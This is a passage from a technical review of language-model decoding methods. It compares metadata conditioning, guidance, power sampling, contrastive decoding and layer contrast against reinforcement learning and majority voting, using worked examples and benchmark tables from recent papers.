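To raise accuracy through the prompt, something in the prompt has to separate reliable text from unreliable text. The address of the website a document came from is an obvious candidate. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed it before every document for the first 90% of a model's training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. They then asked the finished model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, the same questions under different addresses:

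| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

The first address belongs to an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, the second to a trivia site. The model's weights are identical in every row, so the gap of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA shows that the model could give some correct answers that an ordinary prompt didn't bring out. This is better evidence for the mixture account than the toy experiments, because the training data were real web pages. But a trivia site differs from a message board in format and subject as well as reliability, so its address may have helped partly by indicating that a quiz would follow.

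The gain also depends on how the model was trained and prompted. Gao and colleagues gave five solved examples with each question and chose a suitable web address for each of ten tests. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points, from 56.7% to 57.2%, for the model trained with addresses, and by 0.1 points for a standard model trained without them. The solved examples may already show what kind of answer to give, leaving the address little to add. Many of the addresses were invented, such as factquizmaster.com, so the model must have been responding to the words in them rather than to memories of particular sites.

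Fan and colleagues tried a more direct mark of quality. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, each labelled with its address, its topic and format, or a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. At test time they put the best score, or a suitable address or topic, before the question:

| Label used in training | Average accuracy without the label | With the label |
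|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Asking for top-quality text added only 0.4 points on average, less than naming the topic did. A model trained without any labels scored 46.7%, so the quality score added almost nothing overall. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefits of Gao and colleagues' training method, perhaps because they used different data and evaluation software. Their training pages came from a collection already known for high quality, so there was probably little difference in quality for the score to capture. The score also measures a page's educational value, which isn't the same as its accuracy.

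*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) explains a drawback of training with labels, using artificial languages whose rules the researchers control. A model that always sees the label learns more about what each kind of source writes, but gets less practice at inferring the source from the text. If a prompt has no label, the model does well only when the prompt is long enough to make the source clear. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern with web addresses. Training with them helped on unlabelled questions when the prompt included five examples, but made no noticeable difference when it included none.

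All of these accuracy figures come from adding a label at normal strength (γ = 1). Fan and colleagues also applied guidance to the labels, keeping the user's text in both predictions and removing only the label from the weaker one. Their models were too small to answer questions in their own words, so they had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts about health and history for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. They conclude that labels make a model easier to steer, including topic and format labels, which didn't speed up training. These ratings measure how well a small model continues a passage, so they provide little evidence about whether guidance would retrieve more facts.

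A negative prompt could instead mark low quality by imitating a bad source. This would work only if the prompt made the model's answers much worse while leaving its other behavior unchanged. The message board's address lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, so predictions made with it would still contain most of the right answers. When O'Brien and Lewis used the expert itself as the amateur and showed it wrong solutions, it likewise still solved too many problems for the contrast to help much.

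## Does steering one token at a time lead to better whole answers?

Contrastive decoding, layer contrast and guidance all choose one token at a time, but the token that scores best now may lead to worse answers than another token would. Power sampling works with whole answers. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above 1, which makes likely answers more likely, and samples from the resulting distribution.

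### Sharpening each step or the whole answer

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model adding 2 and 2. Its first token is PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN, it always does the calculation, then answers 4 with probability 0.95 and 5 otherwise. After GUESS, it answers 4 with probability 0.55.

| Output | Ordinary sampling | Temperature of 0.25 | Power of 4 |
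|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN, calculate, 4 | 38% | 16.5% | 54.8% |
| PLAN, calculate, 5 | 2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| GUESS, 4 | 33% | 57.7% | 31.2% |
| GUESS, 5 | 27% | 25.8% | 14.0% |
| Correct in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power and renormalises before moving to the next token. PLAN's probability as the first step is therefore 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.1552, or 16.5%. The power distribution applies the same exponent to complete outputs. The three likely outputs get weights of 0.38⁴ = 0.0209, 0.33⁴ = 0.0119 and 0.27⁴ = 0.0053, and the first, which starts with PLAN, has 55% of the total. GUESS is the more likely first step, but its probability is split between the other two outputs.

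Ji and colleagues prove that the two methods always differ by a single factor. If ρ is the power, the power distribution chooses each token like this:

P(token) ∝ p(token)^ρ × F(token)

F(token) = Σ p(continuation | token)^ρ

The sum runs over every way the text could continue after that token. In the example, F is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 for PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 for GUESS. Low-temperature sampling leaves F out. At the last token there is nothing left to write, so the two methods give the same probabilities.

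Strictly speaking, F measures how concentrated the continuations are, though Ji and colleagues describe it as a measure of how good they are. A token with only one possible continuation has an F of 1. If a token leads to ten equally likely wordings of the same correct answer, its F is 10 × 0.1⁴, or 0.001, and it needs to be 5.6 times as likely as a rival with an F of 1 to make up the difference. Concentration is probably a good sign in a calculation, where one correct step often determines the next, but in prose it may only mean that there are few ways to phrase something.

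### What guidance samples from

Guidance has the same problem. Its formula, P(w | c)^γ / P(w)^(γ − 1), applies to whole continuations, but a language model renormalises after every token. Each renormalisation divides by a number that depends on the text so far, so different continuations are divided by different amounts.

Suppose, for example, that a model without a prompt writes two-word texts, half of them about weather and half about music. Its weather texts are "Heavy rain" and "Light rain", equally often. Its music texts are "Heavy metal" 90% of the time and "Light opera" 10% of the time. Now we prompt the model for weather. Both weather texts are certain to be about weather, so P(c | w) is 1 for each and stays 1 when raised to any power. The formula therefore gives "Heavy rain" and "Light rain" equal probability at any guidance strength.

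Token-by-token guidance gives a different result. Without the prompt, the first word is "Heavy" with a probability of 0.7 and "Light" with 0.3. With the prompt, each has a probability of 0.5. At γ = 2, "Heavy" gets a weight of 0.5² / 0.7 = 0.36 and "Light" gets 0.5² / 0.3 = 0.83, so "Light" is chosen 70% of the time. At γ = 3, this rises to 84%. "Heavy" becomes less likely because on its own it suggests music, even though the next word would have made the meaning clear.

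The missing constants would have corrected this. After "Heavy", the unprompted model gives "rain" a probability of 0.25 / 0.7, so the weight of "rain" is 1² / 0.36, or 2.8. After "Light", it is 1² / 0.83, or 1.2. Multiplying the weights from the two steps gives 1 for both texts, which restores the equal shares. Renormalising replaces 2.8 and 1.2 with 1, because "rain" is the only word left to choose. The beam search that Li and colleagues used for contrastive decoding avoids this problem because it compares total scores for whole passages.

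Diffusion language models can fill in their blanks in any order. If such a model fills in the example's second word first, the prompt makes "rain" certain. "Heavy" and "Light" are then equally likely with and without the prompt, so guidance leaves them at 50% each. The order of filling in the blanks can therefore change the distribution, even with the same model, prompt and guidance strength. The rule Schiff and colleagues derived for such models has the same weakness.

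*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from the distribution it targets in diffusion models that work with continuous values, such as image generators. The correct prediction for each denoising step comes from reweighting the clean data towards the prompt and then adding noise. Standard guidance adds the noise first and reweights afterwards, which gives a different prediction.

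Their starting example is a pair of classes that don't overlap, much like the weather and music texts. In their simulations, guidance pushes samples towards the edge of the chosen class, away from the other class, although it should again have no effect. For two classes on separate stretches of a line, they prove that strong guidance puts almost every sample near the far end of the chosen stretch. This removes most of the variety, even if both the model's predictions are perfect.

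They prove a similar result for two overlapping bell curves centred on 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When guidance towards the curve centred on 1 is strong enough, most samples exceed √(γ − 1). At γ = 101 that threshold is 10, while the distribution in the formula peaks at about 2.5. They also show that even a small error in the predictions can make strong guidance produce samples unlike anything in the data. During sampling, a sample can move past the edge of the data and then return. Few training examples lie beyond that edge, so prediction errors there can keep the sample from returning.

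Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model the predictions differently in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. Image models produce much worse pictures without a prompt, so the paper represents the unprompted prediction as one broad bell curve and the prompted one as several distinct clusters. This lets them calculate the guided distribution exactly. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by γ, which exaggerates its features. It also concentrates samples around a single point, the image that the model produces when the starting noise is zero. With clusters at −3 and 3 and γ = 3, the first effect moves the clusters out to −9 and 9, and the second draws samples back towards the middle. They prove that the second effect is limited, so guidance reduces variety without collapsing everything into one image.

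Only some of this applies to ordinary language models, because tokens have no edge to drift towards and the error comes from renormalising rather than from noise. But the weather example shows the same tendency, since guidance favours openings that other topics rarely use, even when both predictions are perfect. This may be one reason Sanchez and colleagues found that guided models solved fewer programming tasks when given 100 attempts. Another possible reason is that the formula itself favours some answers over others when γ is above 1.

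### How power sampling works

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample from the power distribution itself. One cannot do this directly, because renormalising would require adding up the weights of every possible answer. They use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between the weights of two answers. In their version, the model writes up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192:

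1. Write the next block at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and keep everything before it.
3. Rewrite the rest, up to the end of the current block, at the same temperature.
4. Accept or reject the new version according to the formula below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The chance of accepting a new version is:

min(1, [P(new)^ρ × Q(old)] / [P(old)^ρ × Q(new)])

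P is the model's ordinary probability for the text, and Q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce it. The P terms favour more probable texts. The Q terms correct for low-temperature rewriting proposing some texts more often than others.

Suppose the current text in the addition example is "GUESS, 4" and the rewrite is "PLAN, calculate, 4". The ratio is (0.0209 × 0.577) / (0.0119 × 0.165), or about 6, so the sampler always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change 16% of the time. Given enough steps, it visits each answer in proportion to its probability under the power distribution.

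The number of steps needed can be exponentially large, however, and ten steps per block only approximate the target. Karan and Du found that taking two steps instead of none raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by three or four points. Going from two steps to ten added at most three or four more, and further steps made little difference. A power of 4 worked best, but results were fairly stable for any power above 2.

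### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du's main comparison is with versions of the models trained on mathematical problems using GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm introduced earlier. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature of 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
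| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
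| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling scores within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beats it on HumanEval, a programming test. This is impressive because power sampling needs no training and no way of checking answers. However, the HumanEval comparison favours power sampling because GRPO was trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du highlight a 59.8-point lead over GRPO for Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming than it was before training.

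Sampling at low temperature is the more informative comparison. It produces 60% to 80% of the total gain on MATH500 for all three models, without extra computation. Considering whole answers adds the remaining 3 to 8 points. That contribution appears larger on HumanEval, at 6 to 15 points, but a later rerun found a much smaller one.

Power sampling also had higher win rates than GRPO on AlpacaEval for all three models, but only by about a percentage point or less. For Phi-3.5-mini, low-temperature sampling did slightly better than both, with a win rate of 18.2% compared with 17.7% for power sampling.

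### Variety and cost

Power sampling seems to avoid most of the loss of variety in solutions that reinforcement learning often causes. When Karan and Du allowed several attempts per problem on MATH500, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with many attempts it matched the original model. They also found that GRPO's solutions clustered at the highest probabilities under the original model, while those from power sampling were more spread out.

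To measure repetition, Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 problems. With GRPO, 83.3% of the answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their version of power sampling and 58.3% for low temperature. Power sampling therefore kept much more variety than GRPO, but slightly less than low-temperature sampling, which takes less compute.

The original algorithm is slow because each rewrite starts, on average, halfway through the text. If T is the length of the answer, B the block size and N the number of steps per block, the sampler generates about N × T² / (4B) tokens, compared with T for ordinary sampling. With 10 steps per block, blocks of 192 tokens and the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, it generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This ratio grows with length, reaching 40 for an answer of 3,072 tokens, so the method is a poor fit for models that reason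 at great length.

Karan and Du compare this amount of computation to one round of GRPO training on the same number of problems, with eight attempts at each. That is fair for a single test, but a developer trains the model once and has to repeat the sampling for every question.

In theory, the power distribution also favours short answers, for the same reason that a translation model's most probable output is often empty. Suppose no full solution has a probability above one in a trillion, which is roughly the probability of 600 tokens averaging 95.5% each. At a power of 4, all the full solutions together have a weight of at most 10⁻³⁶. An empty answer with a probability of one in a billion would have a weight of 10⁻³⁶ by itself.

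This did not happen in the experiments. On MATH500, answers from power sampling averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. The likely reason is that rewriting at low temperature almost never proposes an empty answer for the sampler to accept. If so, the method succeeds partly because it approximates its target only locally, among answers that already look like proper solutions.

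### Doing the same with less computation

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating F, the factor that low-temperature sampling leaves out. For each of the eight most likely candidates for what comes next, they generate eight trial continuations of limited length, raise each continuation's probability to the power ρ − 1, and average the results. Dividing one noisy estimate by another introduces a bias, so the method also applies a statistical correction. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average.

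On MATH500, this cut the average time per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. The smallest saving was on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25. Accuracy was usually at least as good as with the original sampler. The approach also raised the MATH500 score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 57.7% to 74.8%, compared with 68.2% for low temperature.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) keep Karan and Du's algorithm but change where it starts rewriting. Their paper has the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*. A solution usually depends on a few decisions, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, and the rest works out the consequences. If the main decision comes 20 tokens into a 600-token solution, a random starting point is early enough to change it only about 3% of the time, so most rewrites just rephrase the details.

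Their method starts where the entropy of the model's predictions has just jumped, meaning that several continuations have suddenly become plausible. To check that such jumps mark real decisions, they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. When they started at the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% at the smallest jumps. They also prove, for an idealised tree of solutions, that the number of steps needed depends on the number of decisions, not the number of tokens. The proof assumes that all paths through the tree are about equally likely and that entropy jumps only at decisions, so it is more useful for understanding the idea than for predicting actual running times.

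They reran the competing methods and averaged eight runs for most tests, which also makes their experiments useful. These are the averages across five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 48.6% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| Low temperature | 63.9% | 64.3% | 33.0% | 5.4% |
| Power sampling, random starting points | 67.6% | 67.0% | 32.9% | 7.6% |
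| Power sampling, entropy jumps | 69.9% | 68.4% | 34.1% | 8.9% |

Here, the original form of power sampling beats low temperature by 3.7 points on MATH500 and 2.7 on HumanEval, but has no advantage on GPQA. On AIME, which has the hardest problems, it raises the score nearly twice as much as low temperature does, though scores remain very low. This pattern makes sense if considering whole answers helps mainly when an early choice affects many later steps.

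Starting at entropy jumps helped on every test and produced more likely solutions than starting at random points. A better approximation of the power distribution therefore seems to improve accuracy, at least in the range these samplers reach.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses entropy to save time. Its sampler skips any block in which every prediction is nearly certain, and on HumanEval these can be more than half of the blocks. In the other blocks, it starts just before an uncertain token and compares five rewrites at once. The fastest version, which rewrites only the current block, ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original algorithm on HumanEval and 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast on MATH500.

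Guo and colleagues report accuracy of up to 42.4% on GPQA for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 38.9% for the original, but the higher figure comes from the best of several settings in a single run. Over eight runs, accuracy improved significantly only on MATH500 and stayed about the same on the other two tests, so the evidence for better accuracy is weaker than the evidence for a gain in speed.

Comparisons between these newer methods are hard to trust because many of the numbers come from other papers. Power-SMC, for example, develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the most promising. Guo and colleagues list its GPQA score with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 34.9%, while *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 41.3%. Ji and colleagues report 75.6% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, but Zhou and colleagues got 66.2% when they programmed the method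 themselves. Differences in implementation may explain some of these gaps.

### When the likelier answer is wrong

Power sampling relies entirely on the model's own probabilities, so it can help only if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues make this exact. If C is the chance that a sampled answer is correct, raising the power changes C at a rate of:

C × (1 − C) × (average log-probability of correct answers − average log-probability of wrong answers)

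Both averages are taken under the current power distribution. When the difference is negative, a higher power makes the model less accurate. As the power grows without limit, the difference depends only on the most likely correct answer and the most likely wrong one.

Power sampling can therefore make a wrong answer more likely than the correct one, even when the model gives the correct one more total probability. Suppose a model reaches the right result through six different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and a wrong result through a single solution with a probability of 40%. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. Raising each solution's probability to the power of 4 gives the correct solutions a total weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 and the wrong one a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so accuracy falls to 2.3%. A majority vote over many ordinary samples would choose the right result.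 In the PLAN example, power sampling did better because the most likely single path was correct.

Majority voting is also a strong competitor in practice. Ji and colleagues found that a vote over 16 samples scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ahead of GRPO and their own method, which scored 75.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method did better, scoring 70.8% against 67.0% for the vote. Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it is less suitable for essays. For mathematics, it is a good first option when several times the usual computation is acceptable.

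Xiao and colleagues also found that the best power varies by question. Of 20 problems from MATH500, one did best at a power of 16 and others at intermediate values. Using a power of 4 for all of them gave an average accuracy 17 points lower than choosing the best tested power for each. Some of that gap is noise, because the highest of five estimates tends to be too high.

Their adaptive method has to choose the power without knowing which answers are correct, so it uses agreement between answers instead. It samples a batch of answers, then raises the power if those that agree with the others are also more probable, and lowers it if they are less probable. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed power. However, the adaptive method returns a majority vote over its samples, while the fixed power returns one sample. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the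 adaptive method scored only 2.5 points higher than a plain majority vote.

The adaptive method also raised the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with GRPO, from 49.2% to 54.9%. A fixed power raised it by only 0.2 points with the original sampler and by 1 point with Ji and colleagues' version. Ji and colleagues suggest that GRPO had already done most of the sharpening.

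### Factual questions

None of these experiments tests plain recall of names or dates. GPQA comes closest, because its questions require knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology as well as reasoning, and its results are weak. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the original sampler scored lower than low-temperature sampling for four of the five models, though by less than a point each time. Ji and colleagues report a larger drop for DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored 43.0% at low temperature and 36.4% with their sampler. With only 198 questions, such scores have a margin of error of about seven points.

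There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from power sampling on short factual answers. Its advantage over low temperature comes from accounting for later tokens, and a one-token answer has almost none. In the Australian example, both methods at a power of 4 raise Sydney's probability to 98% and cut Canberra's to less than 2%, the same failure as in the earlier mixture example.

When the answer is a name only a few tokens long, strong power sampling should usually give the same answer as greedy decoding. Greedy decoding was more accurate than random samples in tests by Gekhman and colleagues, so power sampling might well look better than ordinary sampling. A low temperature would give most of that gain.

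Adapting the power would not solve the problem either. When most samples repeat a popular misconception, that answer has both the highest probability and the widest agreement. For example, if most samples named Sydney as Australia's capital, the method of Xiao and colleagues would raise the power because the samples agree.

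## Can decoding change an answer the model is already confident of?

Post-training usually makes a model more certain of its next token, so a decoding method has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. Most models in use today have had post-training, but most of the experiments that introduced contrast and guidance used models without it.

### How post-training narrows the choice

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure the narrowing in *LLM Probability Concentration* with a branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Tuned Llama models usually had branching factors two to five times smaller than their base versions. At the start of an answer, tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

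Some developers release versions of a model from partway through post-training, so the effect of each stage can be measured. In one such family, training on example responses cut the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that judges preferred, then cut it to 2.17. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, preference optimisation had a larger effect than training on example responses.

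Decoding settings matter less when a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. On MMLU's science questions, switching from cautious settings to plain sampling lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues put the typical loss for tuned models at under 10%. But the smallest tuned Llama they tested lost about 20% of its accuracy, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%, so post-training doesn't make every model insensitive to decoding settings.

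Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, ran 14 decoding methods on Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Average entropy on GSM8K fell from 1.05 in the base model to 0.27 in the chat model. On a set of programming tasks, the base model's scores ranged from 7.8% to 21.2% depending on the method, and the chat model's only from 16.0% to 21.6%. These are the results for greedy decoding, contrastive decoding (CD) and DoLa, the layer-contrast method:

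| Test | Base, greedy | Base, CD | Base, DoLa | Chat, greedy | Chat, CD | Chat, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| StrategyQA | 60.8 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| FActScore | – | – | – | 44.7 | 46.1 | 36.4 |
| AlpacaEval | – | – | – | 76.4 | 81.2 | 55.4 |

FActScore measures the share of correct facts in longer answers. After tuning, contrastive decoding's gain halved on GSM8K and almost disappeared on StrategyQA, but the method had the highest AlpacaEval score of all 14 methods. DoLa did badly on the chat model partly because it often failed to end its answers. Shi and colleagues chose the best settings for each test, which favors any method with a setting to adjust.

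*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) claims that contrast methods in general suit pretrained models but can harm fine-tuned ones. This claim fits the DoLa column in the table much better than the contrastive decoding column.

### When only one token is left

When the expert is confident enough, the plausibility mask leaves contrast nothing to choose between. If the top token has probability p, no other token can have more than 1 − p, and the mask requires at least αp. No other token can survive if:

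1 − p < αp, which means p > 1 / (1 + α)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, which makes the limit 0.909. That value of α is still common, and *LoopCD* (2026) uses it for the contrast methods it compares.

The mask often removes every other token even when the top token's probability is well below the limit, because the limit is calculated for the case where a single rival has all the remaining probability. If the top token has 60% and ten others have 4% each, the cut-off is 6% and only the top token survives. In O'Brien and Lewis's version of the mask, a token survives exactly when its logit is within ln(1/α) of the highest.

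| α | Top-token probability above which no rival survives | Largest logit gap a rival can have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 9.2 |

Loosening the mask keeps more tokens as candidates, but a candidate must still outscore the expert's top choice. Suppose the expert gives a wrong token 95% and the right one 5%, odds of 19 to 1. At β = 0.5, the right token scores higher only if the amateur gives odds of more than 19³, or 6,859, to 1 in favour of the wrong one. At β = 1, the odds must exceed 19², or 361, to 1. An amateur could be that confident in a misconception it has learned especially well, but weak models are usually less confident than strong ones.

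The same arithmetic applies to plain guidance, which has no mask. A strong enough contrast will eventually overturn a confident token, but not necessarily in favour of the truth. Take a made-up case with three tokens:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 95% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Right name | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Stray fragment | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 100 |

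At β = 2 (a guidance strength of 3), the fragment scores highest because the amateur assigns it almost no probability. The right name gains nothing because its probability is the same in both predictions.

### Confident errors before and after tuning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often tuned models are confidently wrong. They compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The models answered using greedy decoding. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95.

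| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

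The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts. They matter more to a user than the raw increase because tuning also made the models confident of many more correct answers. A confident answer from the tuned Mistral-7B was wrong about one time in four, compared with one in 25 for the base model. Still, 84% to 95% of the tuned models' wrong answers fell below the 0.95 threshold, so most of their errors should be easier for decoding to change than the confident ones.

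Sampling seldom helped with the confident errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors persisted, as did 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's. The correct answer appeared about 7% of the time for Mistral and 6% for Qwen. A majority vote among such samples would mostly repeat the mistake.

The link between these errors and the mask's limit is approximate, because the limit applies to each token, while the paper averages confidence across tokens. A three-token name with probabilities of 0.86, 1 and 1 has a mean of 0.951, so it counts as confident. But an alternative first token could still have a probability of 0.14 and pass the mask.

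The logit gap between the top two candidates for an answer's first token allows a more direct comparison. Huang and colleagues measured its average at each stage of one Llama-3.1-8B model's training:

| Stage | Confident errors | Average first-token gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 1.26 |
| After training on example responses | 258 | 1.47 |
| After preference optimisation | 621 | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 2.02 |

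With α at 0.1, the mask removes the runner-up when its gap to the top token exceeds 2.3. The average gap stayed below 2.3 even at the end, so on many questions contrast could still have changed the answer to the runner-up. In Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral-7B, the average gap reached 3.85, but Zephyr often answers in whole sentences, so its first token may be just "The" rather than the answer.

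The size of the increase in confident errors is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B goes from 50 to 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 in a test of prompt formats. Every tuned model is also 8 to 11 points less accurate than its base in the main comparison, while tuned models are more accurate in an appendix. The paper is a preprint, and it covers only short factual answers from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, could behave differently.

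Two other papers found an effect in the same direction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning regardless of the dataset used.

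### Layer contrast on confident errors

Huang and colleagues also tested whether layer contrast could correct such errors. They multiplied an earlier layer's logits by a strength λ and subtracted the result from the last layer's logits, without a plausibility mask. For each of two models, they used 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and they accepted a setting only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers.

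Across 24 combinations of model, layer, strength and scaling, the best acceptable settings gained two to four answers overall. These five show the range:

| Model and layer subtracted | λ | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 35 of 36 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 24 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 34 | 0.5 | 8 | 89 | −81 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 31 of 32 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
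| Mistral-7B, layer 20 | 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |

The last setting has the highest net gain but loses too many correct answers to qualify. It would do worse in practice, because Mistral's confident correct answers outnumber its confident errors by three to one. If the same rates held across all of them, the setting would correct about 150 wrong answers and turn about 330 correct ones wrong. Even Qwen's gain of four is uncertain, since the true loss rate could be up to about 1.5% even though none of the 200 correct answers was lost.

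No mask was used, so masking can't explain these poor results. The correct answer was too far behind the model's top choice. On confident errors, its first token trailed the top token by about 10 logits on average, so the top token was more than 17,000 times as likely. A mask would keep the correct token only if α were below about 0.00006, which would also let in many junk tokens. Even among the tokens ranked second to fifth, 27% in Mistral and 39% in Qwen were fragments or punctuation.

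Correct answers to the more popular TriviaQA questions ranked higher, with a median rank of 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen, compared with 42 and 16 on PopQA. But even when the correct token ranked second to fifth, its median gap from the top token was 4.5 to 5.3 logits, about twice what the usual mask allows.

In a larger test of DoLa on four tuned models, Huang and colleagues reran greedy decoding as a control. They counted an error as eliminated if the model gave the right answer or declined to answer. DoLa eliminated 6.2% of Mistral's confident errors, compared with 3.7% for the control. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.4% and 3.2%. On Qwen3-8B, DoLa eliminated 5.7% but spoiled almost a fifth of the correct answers.

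Putting new information in the prompt worked far better. Mistral corrected well over half of its confident errors when the prompt included a passage or database entry containing the answer, but about three in ten remained wrong.

### Gains at uncertain tokens

Contrast has more chances to change the output in a long solution, which usually includes some uncertain steps even when a tuned model writes it. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply contrast only at those steps, which they identify by checking whether the model's confidence in a new token is unusually low compared with its confidence in recent ones. Their amateur is the same model, given a copy of its reasoning so far in which meaningless placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident of.

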